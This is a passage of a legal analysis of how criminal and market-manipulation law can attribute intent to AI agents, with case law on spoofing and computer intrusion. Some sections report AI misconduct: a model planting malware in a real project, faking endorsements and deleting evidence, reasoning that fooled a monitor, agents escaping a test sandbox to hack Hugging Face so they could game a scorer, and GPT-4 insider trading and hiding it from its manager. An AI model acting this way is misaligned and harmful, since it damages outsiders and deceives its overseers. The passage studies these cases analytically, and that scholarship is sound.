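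In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose measuring how much functional intent a system has. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (starting things unprompted), temporal commitment and coherence, then averages the five scores. An average below 1.0 is level 0, an average from 3.0 up to 3.6 is level 3, and anything higher is level 4. They give a hypothetical contract-drafting agent about 3.0, which would justify requiring a lawyer to approve its key clauses. Developers could also lower the score, for instance by limiting the agent's memory.

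The average can mislead. A system that scores zero on foresight and full marks on everything else gets 3.2, which puts it in level 3, even though a system that foresees nothing cannot intend any consequence under Ashton's definition. The score also describes the system in general, whereas a court has to decide whether the system intended a particular result at a particular time. Chiappetta and Mahari mean the score as a guide to how much human oversight a system needs, which seems a better use for it than deciding a trial, and they say it still needs validation.

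### Can an artefact intend anything?

Many scholars think it is a misuse of the word "intent" to apply it to AI agents. Ayres and Balkin treat AI programs as agents that create risks but lack intentions. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer has at most derived intentionality, meaning that its internal states are about something only because of the people who designed it. The behavioural test gives this view some support, because a thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, and so by that test it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it fits better the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

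Gervais and Nay answer Searle that law has never required intent to be original. This is convincing for contracts, where the law used an objective test long before AI, but less so for crime, because purpose under the *Model Penal Code* has to be conscious and the definition of functional intent deliberately leaves consciousness out. The comparison with companies also has a gap, as Ashton acknowledges. It may be possible to attribute intent to a company only because it is made up of people with their own intentions, and an AI agent contains no such people. A legislature could decide that functional intent is enough for an offence, but the definitions alone don't bring it within existing statutes.

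Even if an agent has intent, its principal may not share it. The alarm company's agent may aim to cause fear while the sales manager aims only to make sales. Criminal law can normally hold someone liable for helping or encouraging another's offence, but Ashton notes that it can't do so when the other party is an AI system, because an AI system can't commit an offence. Functional intent therefore undermines the claim that nothing intended the act, but it doesn't change the manager's own state of mind.

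An agent's intent gives the manager something to know about. Suppose the company's pre-launch tests show that the agent stops sending burglar messages once the householder is frightened. If the manager reads that result and launches anyway, the manager will find it hard to argue that the fear was a surprise. Ashton similarly argues, in discussing wilful blindness, that a principal who could easily have checked an agent's intent has less excuse for not knowing it. Awkwardly, this might lead a company that suspects nothing to prefer not to test.

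### The attack on a software project in July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

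In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The Record reports that when another user publicly identified the malware, the model removed the evidence, claimed the code was there by accident and arranged more fake endorsements, timed to look independent. According to AISI (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

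A jury would have little difficulty finding intent if a human had done this, because concealment and a false excuse are classic evidence of it. The definitions lead to the same answer. The model pressured the maintainer to accept the code because it needed that acceptance to get the data, so deceiving the maintainer was a means to that end and therefore directly intended.

Harming the maintainer, by contrast, did not help the model get the data, so that harm can only have been a side effect. For oblique intent, the model must have been almost certain that it would harm a real person. But in its reasoning it called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

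*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that description mattered. The researchers took the model's summary of its work just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools. In separate runs, they asked it whether an attack would hurt anyone real. With about four pieces of evidence added, most of the model's answers were that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three runs out of 25.

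Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven that the researchers tested this way, including models from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all from Anthropic.

Whether Mythos 5 obliquely intended harm in the heavily edited replays depends on which of its outputs counts as its own estimate. Its answers to direct questions would suggest that it did. But the test in criminal law is what a person was aware of while acting, and people can often work out the right answer when asked, even if they hadn't thought about it at the time. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any reasoning about real-world harm.

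Recklessness seems a better fit for at least some runs. In one replay, Mythos 5 wrote that a real user was active in a public discussion and that it should be careful, then carried on because the whole thing was "presumably staged". A human who reasoned like that would have seen the risk and taken it anyway. The case for recklessness is weaker in the original incident, because without the added evidence the model usually wrote that the maintainer was simulated.

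The researchers also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. The rates for the later Anthropic models were 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, but these models were also much more likely to recognise that they were being tested. When Mythos 5 held back, it was usually because of practical obstacles. Stopping for that reason doesn't show a lack of harmful intent, so the 60% figure probably understates how often the model was pursuing the attack.

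### Whether stated reasoning is good evidence

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to make their intent easier to examine than a human defendant's. But the events of 2026 suggest that Ashton was too optimistic in 2021 in writing that an algorithm's judgements about what it foresaw would be "presumably perfectly observable".

After its models broke into real systems in four incidents during tests, Anthropic first said that they had attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In one of the incidents, Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Separate copies of the model that saw the same system responses without the preceding context were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Mythos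 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar slant. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 saw a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

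Rerunning the model with different facts is better evidence. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed that nobody real was involved, evidence against that belief should have made it attack less. In AISI's reruns, 16 pieces of such evidence made no difference, so the stated belief probably did not drive the attack there. The belief may have mattered elsewhere, because in Anthropic's reruns of its own incident the model stopped once the evidence was unambiguous. All of these reruns were simulations, so a model that suspected it was in one was right. AISI's reruns also did not apply the test from Ward and colleagues, which would have meant giving the model the access it was seeking and checking whether it left the maintainer alone.

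Courts give more weight to a defendant's admissions than to excuses, and the same approach makes sense for a model's reasoning. The reasoning about when to post the fake endorsements is strong evidence that the model was trying to deceive, because it describes a plan that the model then carried out. The claim that the maintainer was a character in an exercise is weak evidence, because it removed an obstacle to finishing the task. This distinction matters to anyone who relies on logs. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

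### What ordinary people think

If judges leave the meaning of intent to juries, ordinary people's intuitions about machine minds could decide cases. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer gave 513 participants a story in which a human, a group agent such as a company, or a robot knowingly runs a risk of serious harm. Participants ascribed similar levels of recklessness and desire to harm to all three, and blamed them to a similar degree. They were generally unwilling to say that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense, even when given that option.

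Participants blamed the robot less when the harm actually happened than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest this may be because people sense the danger of letting the responsible humans escape blame. Their other experiment that year, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, gives some reason to worry that humans could escape blame this way. They told 347 people about an AI system that risked poisoning others with a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system was, the more willing people were to say it knew of the risk, and the more blame seemed to shift to it from its human user.

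The participants were responding to short stories about imaginary machines, and they heard no evidence or directions from a judge. Still, their answers suggest that jurors may find it natural to say that an AI agent meant to do something. A company on trial would then have a good reason to describe its agent as clever and independent, since this could shift blame to the agent, which the jury cannot convict.

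## Manipulative intent in financial markets

Firms have used computer programs to place orders on exchanges for decades, so courts have looked for the intent behind a program more often in finance than in almost any other field. Intent is unusually important there because a manipulator's orders can look just like an honest trader's.

### The same orders from a hedger and a spoofer

Suppose corn futures (contracts to buy or sell corn at a fixed price on a later date) are trading at $4.50 a bushel, and each contract covers 5,000 bushels. A grain company has 2 million bushels in storage and worries that the price will fall. It places an order to sell 400 contracts at $4.50, which would lock in a price for all of its corn. Another desk at the company already has an order to buy 20 contracts at $4.47.

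Other traders see the large order, conclude that there is plenty of corn for sale, and lower their own prices. One of them sells the second desk its 20 contracts at $4.47. Just then an ethanol plant agrees to buy all the stored corn, so the company no longer needs the large order and cancels it.

Suppose a spoofer who owns no corn places the same two orders and cancels the large one at the same moment. The spoofer wanted only the 20 contracts. The large order pushed the price down by three cents, which saved $3,000 on 100,000 bushels. The grain company would have been happy if someone had accepted its large order, but the spoofer would have had to deliver 2 million bushels of corn or buy the contracts back, losing $20,000 for every cent the price had risen.

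The exchange's records look the same in both cases, and the grain company also saved $3,000. But only the spoofer broke the US ban on spoofing, because only the spoofer placed the large order intending to cancel it. The behavioural test from Ward and colleagues separates the two traders. If the large order were certain not to move the price, the grain company would still have placed it, but the spoofer would not.

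In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Lek Securities Corporation et al*, the federal judge Denise Cote (2017) quoted an earlier ruling that sometimes "scienter is the only factor that distinguishes legitimate trading from improper manipulation". Lek, a New York broker, gave a foreign day-trading firm called Avalon access to US stock markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, alleged that Avalon had engaged hundreds of thousands of times in layering, a form of spoofing that uses many orders at different prices.

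One trader had explained the method in an email to Lek's chief executive. With a stock trading between $90.09 and $90.14, the traders would place buy orders at $90.10, $90.11 and so on until the price reached $90.20. They would then sell at that price, cancel the buy orders and do the same thing in reverse until they could buy the shares back at $90.05.

Lek's lawyers argued that these were "live, real, and actionable" orders that anyone could have accepted. Cote refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that an order on the open market can be manipulative and that the traders' intentions were a question for trial. A jury later found Avalon and the two men who ran it liable. The court ordered each of the three to pay $7.5 million, and an appeals court affirmed the judgment, according to the SEC (2022).

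Lek's lawyers complained that the SEC had not alleged what Avalon's individual day traders had in mind. Cote answered that the SEC was suing Avalon and its two principals, so it had to support only their liability with facts. One of the principals had allegedly advertised the firm to traders as one of the few places that still allowed layering. As with innocent agency, a person who runs a manipulative scheme and has the required state of mind could be liable even if the trader or AI agent placing the orders does not understand the scheme.

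Lek also installed software that blocked a trader who had ten more orders on one side of the market than on the other. Within a week, according to the complaint, it had raised Avalon's limit to 100. The SEC called the control "mere window-dressing". A firm that loosens an AI agent's limits whenever they reduce profits would leave similar evidence.

### What the design of a program can prove

Michael Coscia's prosecution shows how a court can find intent in an automated strategy. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017) upheld on appeal his conviction for spoofing and commodities fraud and his three-year prison sentence. In one series of trades, Coscia's program offered to sell five copper contracts at 32755 (in the exchange's price units), slightly above the market. It then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and the apparent demand pulled the price up until someone bought the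 five contracts. Next it offered to buy five contracts at 32750 and placed sell orders for 184 contracts, which pushed the price back down. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia's programs repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million in about ten weeks.

The programs cancelled the large orders after a few milliseconds, when someone accepted part of a large order, or when the small order was complete. Coscia had not set the small orders to cancel in the same way. When asked why, he told the regulator, "That's just how it was programmed."

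Coscia also argued that he was no different from other high-frequency traders, who cancel 98% of their orders. Ripple replied that the crime depends on intent at the moment of placing the order. A lawful trader cancels because of something that happens afterwards, whereas a spoofer never wants the order to go through.

This line is less clean than it sounds, because Coscia's orders also had conditions attached and other traders did accept a few of them. What gave him away was the nature of the conditions. A trader who wants to sell 50 contracts does not usually withdraw the offer because someone has bought five. (There are innocent reasons for doing so, since a sudden purchase may be a sign that the buyer knows something. But it would be strange to apply that caution only to the large orders.)

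Ripple listed six pieces of evidence that Coscia had intended to cancel his large orders. Two came from the programmer, Jeremiah Park, who testified that he had designed the programs to avoid filling those orders and that the orders were meant to "pump" the market. The other four were statistics. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, for example, about 36% of Coscia's small orders were filled but only 0.08% of the large ones.

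The trading statistics counted as evidence about Coscia because they corroborated a plan that he had commissioned. An AI agent that taught itself to spoof would produce the same statistics, but there would be no programmer like Park to testify. The statistics would show what the agent was doing, and perhaps that it had functional intent, but not that anyone at the firm had asked for spoofing.

Human spoofers also reveal their intent in other ways. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, colleagues of three former JPMorgan precious metals traders testified at their trial that the three had taught them to spoof and had become angry when someone accepted one of the fake orders. An AI agent won't get angry, but investigators could check whether it rushes to reverse a trade after someone accepts a supposedly genuine order.

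### The programmer whose client was a spoofer

The prosecution of Jitesh Thakkar shows that a program's design may be weak evidence of its programmer's intent. Thakkar, who ran a software company in Illinois, built a trading program for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. One function repeatedly moved Sarao's orders to the back of the queue at their price, so that other traders' orders would be filled first. US prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting Sarao's spoofing, and Sarao testified for the prosecution.

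At Thakkar's 2019 trial, the judge acquitted him of conspiracy before the case reached the jury. The jurors could not agree on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped them. The function Thakkar wrote was at least as suspicious as Coscia's cancellation rules. But Coscia had commissioned his program and profited from its trades, whereas Thakkar had written software to Sarao's specification, so the prosecution had to show that he knew what Sarao was doing and meant to help.

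The developer of a general-purpose AI agent is even less directly involved in the trade than Thakkar was. Thakkar built a specific function that made an order less likely to go through, while a developer whose model can write any trading strategy has made no comparable choice, unless they learn that a particular customer is using the model to spoof and help anyway.

### Wanting a higher price is not enough

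In *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, lost a case against the trading firm DRW and its founder, Don Wilson. DRW had bought futures linked to interest rates, which paid it more when their official daily price was higher. The exchange calculated that price partly from bids placed near the end of the day. DRW placed bids that raised the price, which the CFTC said was manipulation.

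Under the older US law that applied, the CFTC had to prove that DRW could influence the price, that the price was artificial, and that DRW both caused the artificial price and specifically intended to cause it. To prove attempted manipulation, the CFTC did not have to show an artificial price, but it still had to show that intent. Judge Richard Sullivan found the CFTC's case circular. It treated the price as artificial because DRW's bids had influenced it, but every serious bid can influence a price.

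The judge also found that DRW honestly wanted to trade at the prices it bid and believed that the resulting prices reflected supply and demand, according to FinanceFeeds' *CFTC not to appeal NY Court ruling in market manipulation case*. DRW thought that the contracts were worth more than other traders realised. There was no evidence that its bids had deterred anyone, and the CFTC conceded that the bids broke no exchange rule.

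An AI agent can therefore intend to move a price without having manipulative intent. In the previous section's example, an agent placed a large buy order because it wanted to sell at a higher price. That was manipulative because the agent did not want the shares. For some agents, engineers can directly test whether the agent wants a trade. An agent that bids $100 for a contract it estimates is worth $102 has a reason to want the trade. If it bids $100 but estimates the value at $95, it needs some other reason for bidding, and the effect on the price is an obvious candidate.

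### When the other side is a machine

Delegation by the victim can also create a problem. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to drive up the price of MNGO, the token of the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets. The platform's software then let him borrow about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies, using contracts tied to the inflated token as collateral. Eisenberg called this a "successful and legal trading strategy".

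A jury convicted Avraham Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The following year, Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud. The judge vacated the commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district, so that part of the ruling does not establish that the trading was lawful. On the wire fraud charge, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge saw no evidence that users of the "borrow" function had to promise to repay. The platform had no terms of service, and its software measured the value of the collateral itself, so Eisenberg had not given it false information.

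This gap differs from the one in the earlier cases. Eisenberg plainly intended to take the money, but the judge found no false statement because the software had not required him to make one. The platform's design mattered only for the alleged fraud on the platform itself. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged the alleged manipulation of MNGO on other platforms by its impact on the broader market.

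The prosecutors have appealed, and the appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet. In a brief filed in December 2025, they argue that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay and that the platform's user guide required borrowers to pay interest. They also compare the platform's algorithm to the software banks use to approve loans, and point out that people controlled the algorithm and could pause it, as they did after the exploit.

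The comparison with a bank is persuasive when someone lies to the software. A person who invents a salary on an online loan form should not escape a fraud charge just because no employee read the form. It is harder to say whether rigging the price that the software will look up is equivalent to lying to it. If it isn't, people who let AI agents trade or lend for them may have less protection against being tricked than people who trade or lend themselves.

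### Trading agents that learned to manipulate

In these cases, people devised the manipulation. Researchers have since shown in simulations that a trading agent can come up with manipulative strategies on its own.

In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), the computer scientist David Byrd put a hand-written spoofing program into a simulated stock market and trained a second system to recognise its behaviour. He then replaced the spoofing program with an agent that learned by trial and error and was rewarded only for profit. The best strategy it learned was spoofing. When Byrd used the recognition system to penalise behaviour that resembled spoofing, the agent earned less but still made a profit.

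Takanobu Mizuta reported a similar result in *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (2020). Mizuta tested an artificial market with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and modifies the most successful strategies. The algorithm arrived at manipulation although Mizuta had not programmed it to manipulate.

These simulated markets are much simpler than real ones, and spoofing is profitable only if other traders react to the orders they see. Simulated traders may be easier to fool than professionals who have been losing money to spoofers for years. But the experiments make it harder for a developer to claim that nobody could have expected an agent to learn spoofing. The training method also matters, because historical prices do not react to new orders, so an agent trained only on them cannot learn how to manipulate prices. A firm that trains its agent in a simulator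 where prices do react, and rewards it only for profit, gives it both the opportunity and the incentive to learn manipulation.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied collusion between trading agents in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). In their simulated market, several agents have better information than everyone else about an asset's value, and each decides how much to trade. Other participants trade for unrelated reasons, which partly hides the informed agents' trades. The informed agents use Q-learning, a simple method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. They cannot communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

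A simplified example shows why they might cooperate anyway. Suppose two agents know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price. The price rises by $1 for every 100 shares they buy, and they pay the final price for all their shares.

| Agent A buys | Agent B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | $8.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 300 | 300 | $6.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
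| 450 | 300 | $7.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

If the agents compete, each buys 400 shares, and neither can gain by changing its order alone. Both do better if each buys only 300, but then either could gain by buying 450 at the other's expense. In some of the simulated markets, the agents learned to deter this. They traded cautiously until the price moved in a way that suggested someone had bought too much, then traded aggressively for a while, which made overbuying unprofitable.

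In noisier markets, the trading agents reached a similar outcome for a different reason. An agent that lost money on a large trade through bad luck would rate large trades as unprofitable and stop testing them. Eventually all the agents traded cautiously, and all of them earned more than they would have by competing. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this "artificial stupidity". Functional intent might fit the agents that punish each other, but it is a stretch to say that agents intend to collude when they have only stopped testing large trades after unlucky losses.

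The study's agents were simple, similar to one another and trained over a huge number of rounds. Real trading firms use different systems and keep changing them, which should make stable collusion harder. The result therefore shows that agents can collude without being told to, but not how often this happens on real exchanges.

Language models raise a slightly different issue because they can already know the rules. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio for a struggling firm and gave it a tip about a merger that was not yet public. Its instructions made clear that management did not approve of insider trading. In most runs it traded on the tip anyway, and it usually gave its manager some other reason for the trade. Although this was insider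 dealing rather than manipulation, an agent that hides the reason for a trade from its own firm makes it harder to show that anyone there knew about it.

### How American and European rules treat an agent that learned to spoof

If a firm tells an AI agent to trade profitably and the agent learns to spoof, the firm's liability depends heavily on which rule the authorities use.

US commodities law has several intent standards. The traditional ban on price manipulation requires specific intent to create an artificial price. The spoofing ban requires intent to cancel a bid or offer before it is executed, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) said in 2013 guidance that recklessness is not enough. But in 2010 Congress gave the CFTC a broader power against manipulation and fraud, modelled on securities law, and the CFTC's Rule 180.1 covers reckless as well as intentional conduct. The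 claim against the trading firm DRW was governed by the older law.

US securities law is similar to Rule 180.1. In *Lek*, Judge Cote described recklessness as "highly unreasonable" conduct that departs extremely from ordinary care. Her description, unlike the *Model Penal Code*'s, does not mention conscious awareness of the risk, although other decisions require the danger to have been known or obvious. Section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act requires no scienter, but it covers only practices that operate as a fraud on buyers.

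The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, in force since 2016, defines manipulation mainly by its effects. It covers an order that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or that is likely to keep the price at an artificial level. It mentions algorithmic strategies and cancelled orders. An order is exempt if the person who placed it shows that they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator has formally accepted. Regulators can impose administrative fines under this rule without proving intent. A separate directive requires most member states to make market manipulation a crime, but only when it is serious and intentional.

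| Rule | State of mind required | Nobody at the firm noticed the spoofing | Firm noticed and left the agent running |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on price manipulation | Intent to create an artificial price | Not liable | Liable if the firm wanted the artificial prices |
| US spoofing ban | Intent to cancel the order | Not liable | Uncertain, because knowledge may not amount to intent |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 and US securities fraud rules | Recklessness is enough | Liable only if the danger was obvious | Probably liable |
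| Section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act | None, but carelessness matters in practice | Possibly liable if the agent deceived buyers | Probably liable if the agent deceived buyers |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation | None for the main definition | Probably liable | Probably liable |
| EU criminal directive | Intent | Not liable | Depends on how national law defines intent |

The EU's effects-based rule only partly solves the problem of missing intent. In the corn example, both large orders had the same effect on the price. Only the spoofer's order sent a false signal, because the spoofer did not want to sell anything, while the grain company really had 2 million bushels for sale. A regulator therefore cannot tell the orders apart by their effect on the market alone, and still needs to find out whether the trader wanted the trade.

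With an AI agent, the regulator could judge whether orders are misleading from the agent's behaviour, without finding a human who meant to deceive. If the agent cancels its large orders whenever a buyer gets close, the orders are misleading whatever the firm intended. This is an advantage over the US spoofing ban, under which a prosecutor with the same evidence would still have to find a person with the required intent.

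Under section 20(a) of the US Securities Exchange Act, a company that controls a wrongdoer can be liable for the wrongdoer's violation unless the company acted in good faith. The broker Lek faced such a claim over Sergey Pustelnik, an Avalon principal who also worked for Lek. The provision may not work for AI agents, because it applies to those who control a "person" who is liable. Like an employer's liability for employees, it depends on a human having committed the violation.

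### Yadav's and Azzutti's objections

*The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), by the law professor Yesha Yadav, argues that changing the required state of mind would not fix the law. Intent is a poor fit because people write trading algorithms in advance and cannot foresee everything the algorithms will do when they interact with others. Negligence is also hard to apply, because small errors are normal in automated markets and it is hard to say which of them a careful firm would have prevented. Strict liability requires no proof of intent or carelessness, but a firm that has to pay for every unavoidable error may trade less or leave the market.

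Coscia's conviction partly answers Yadav's objection about intent. His programs were automatic and extremely fast, yet a jury had little trouble working out their purpose. But Coscia had asked for a decoy, and the objection is much stronger when a firm asks only for profit, as Byrd did.

The objection to negligence seems weaker now than it did in 2016. Now that researchers have shown that agents rewarded only for profit can learn to spoof, a careful firm can test for spoofing before it lets an agent trade. It can also compare how often the agent's large and small orders are filled, a comparison that helped convict Coscia. These checks won't catch every kind of manipulation, but a firm that never checked would struggle to call the spoofing an unavoidable error.

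*Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021), by Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and H. Siegfried Stiehl, criticised EU law for still relying on human intent or foreseeability to assign responsibility, even though a self-learning system may manipulate in ways that its developers neither planned nor understand. Azzutti discussed enforcement further in *AI trading and the limits of EU law enforcement in deterring market manipulation* (2022). A prohibition deters firms only if they expect the authorities to detect a violation, prove it and punish someone. AI trading makes all three harder, especially if an agent spreads its orders across several exchanges and no single supervisor sees the whole pattern.

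Besides banning market manipulation, EU law requires investment firms that use algorithmic trading to have controls that prevent anyone from using their systems for market abuse, and to test and monitor those systems. A regulator can penalise a firm for missing or ineffective controls without proving why a network placed a particular order. This helps when the network's decisions are hard to explain, but it helps less when manipulation is hard to detect, because a supervisor who never notices the pattern has no reason to inspect the controls.

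Neither the American nor the European rules deal well with the agents in the experiment by Dou, Goldstein and Ji. Those agents made money by buying less than they would have under competition. Their orders were all genuine, with none placed only to be cancelled. Their trading is hard to call a false signal, and no human intended it. Competition law is a more natural source of a remedy, but the authorities usually have to prove an agreement, as they do when sellers fix prices.

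## Knowledge and authorisation in computer intrusion law

Liability under hacking law depends on whether the defendant meant to enter a computer and whether they had permission. AI agents complicate both questions. In 2026, AI agents being tested broke into other companies' computers although nobody had told them to. In a separate dispute, Amazon argued that its customers' right to use their accounts does not extend to their AI agents.

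### What each clause of the US statute requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 and has amended many times, is the main US law against hacking. The text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* contains these offences:

| Clause | What it covers | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Taking national security secrets | Knowing | Reason to believe the secrets could injure the US or help a foreign nation, and wilful disclosure or retention |
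| (a)(2) | Obtaining information | Intentional | None stated |
| (a)(3) | Entering a nonpublic federal government computer | Intentional | None stated |
| (a)(4) | Fraud | Knowing | Intent to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending code or commands that cause damage | No access needed, but the sending must be knowing | Intent to cause damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Access that causes damage | Intentional | Recklessness about the damage |
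| (a)(5)(C) | Access that causes damage and loss | Intentional | None stated |
| (a)(6) | Trafficking in passwords | No access needed | Knowledge and intent to defraud |
| (a)(7) | Extortion by threats involving a computer | No access needed | Intent to extort |

Clauses (5)(B) and (5)(C) cover unintended damage, but only when the access itself was intentional. Suppose a student deliberately uses a stolen password to look around a hospital's computer system, and the student's searches crash it. If the student wanted the crash, clause (5)(A) applies. If the student saw that the searches might crash the system and carried on, (5)(B) applies, and if the risk never occurred to the student, (5)(C) still does. But if the student writes a program to catalogue the university library, and a bug sends it into the hospital's system instead, none of the three clauses applies, because the student intended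 neither the access nor the damage. This is true even if it was reckless to run the program untested.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has a model jury instruction for the recklessness clause, *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*. Jurors must find separately that the defendant "intentionally accessed a computer without authorization" and that the defendant recklessly impaired data or a system as a result. A Senate report on the 1986 Act explained that "intentionally" meant the access had to be the person's "conscious objective", so knowing it would happen may not be enough.

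### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI (2026), it ran the models with reduced refusals and without the filters that normally stop them from pursuing dangerous cyber activity, to measure their maximum ability. It also isolated the test environment from the internet, apart from one channel for downloading software packages.

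The agents found a way out through that channel. Between about 9 and 13 July, some 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and other methods. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until about a week after it happened. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said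 so publicly a day later.

But OpenAI's staff had switched off the safeguards. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents moving through OpenAI's own network, and the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI has since written that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

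The research groups METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to investigate, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the test answers by cheating, and they intended to trick the scorer into accepting those answers as legitimate. OpenAI had initially said that the agents wanted the answers themselves.

This matters little under clause (a)(2), which covers obtaining information for any reason, but it means the fraud clause fits poorly, because the agents were trying to deceive OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, was confident that OpenAI had acted without malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A lack of malice is not in itself a defence, since most of the CFAA's offences do not require malice.

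### The Anthropic and Medicare intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review records of its own tests. In late July, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had got into the production systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, report that Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration". Someone had left test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no access.

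Finding a human who intended these intrusions is even harder. OpenAI's staff had at least seen agents escape, but Anthropic's staff, unlike the testers in the UK AI Security Institute incident, apparently believed that there was no connection for agents to escape through.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". That criticism does not establish the basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data under Australia's Criminal Code, which requires a person who intends to cause the access and knows that it is unauthorised.

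### Recklessness about the wrong thing

Cohen and her colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think the recklessness clause could expose a company in OpenAI's position to liability. In their view, a prosecutor could argue that the company recklessly disregarded a known risk by running a highly capable model on a hacking task with the safeguards deliberately turned off and some connection to the outside world.

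That may be a fair description of the test. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* takes the opposite view, because removing safeguards is standard practice when testing a model's hacking ability and OpenAI had tried to contain the models. But the article appeared before OpenAI disclosed the June alert. A company that keeps running its agents on hacking tasks after seeing them reach the internet without permission is in a worse position than one whose containment fails without warning.

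A more basic problem with the theory is that the clause covers only someone who deliberately enters a computer and is reckless about the damage this causes. OpenAI's staff were, at worst, reckless about whether their agents would enter someone else's computer at all, which is not an offence under the statute.

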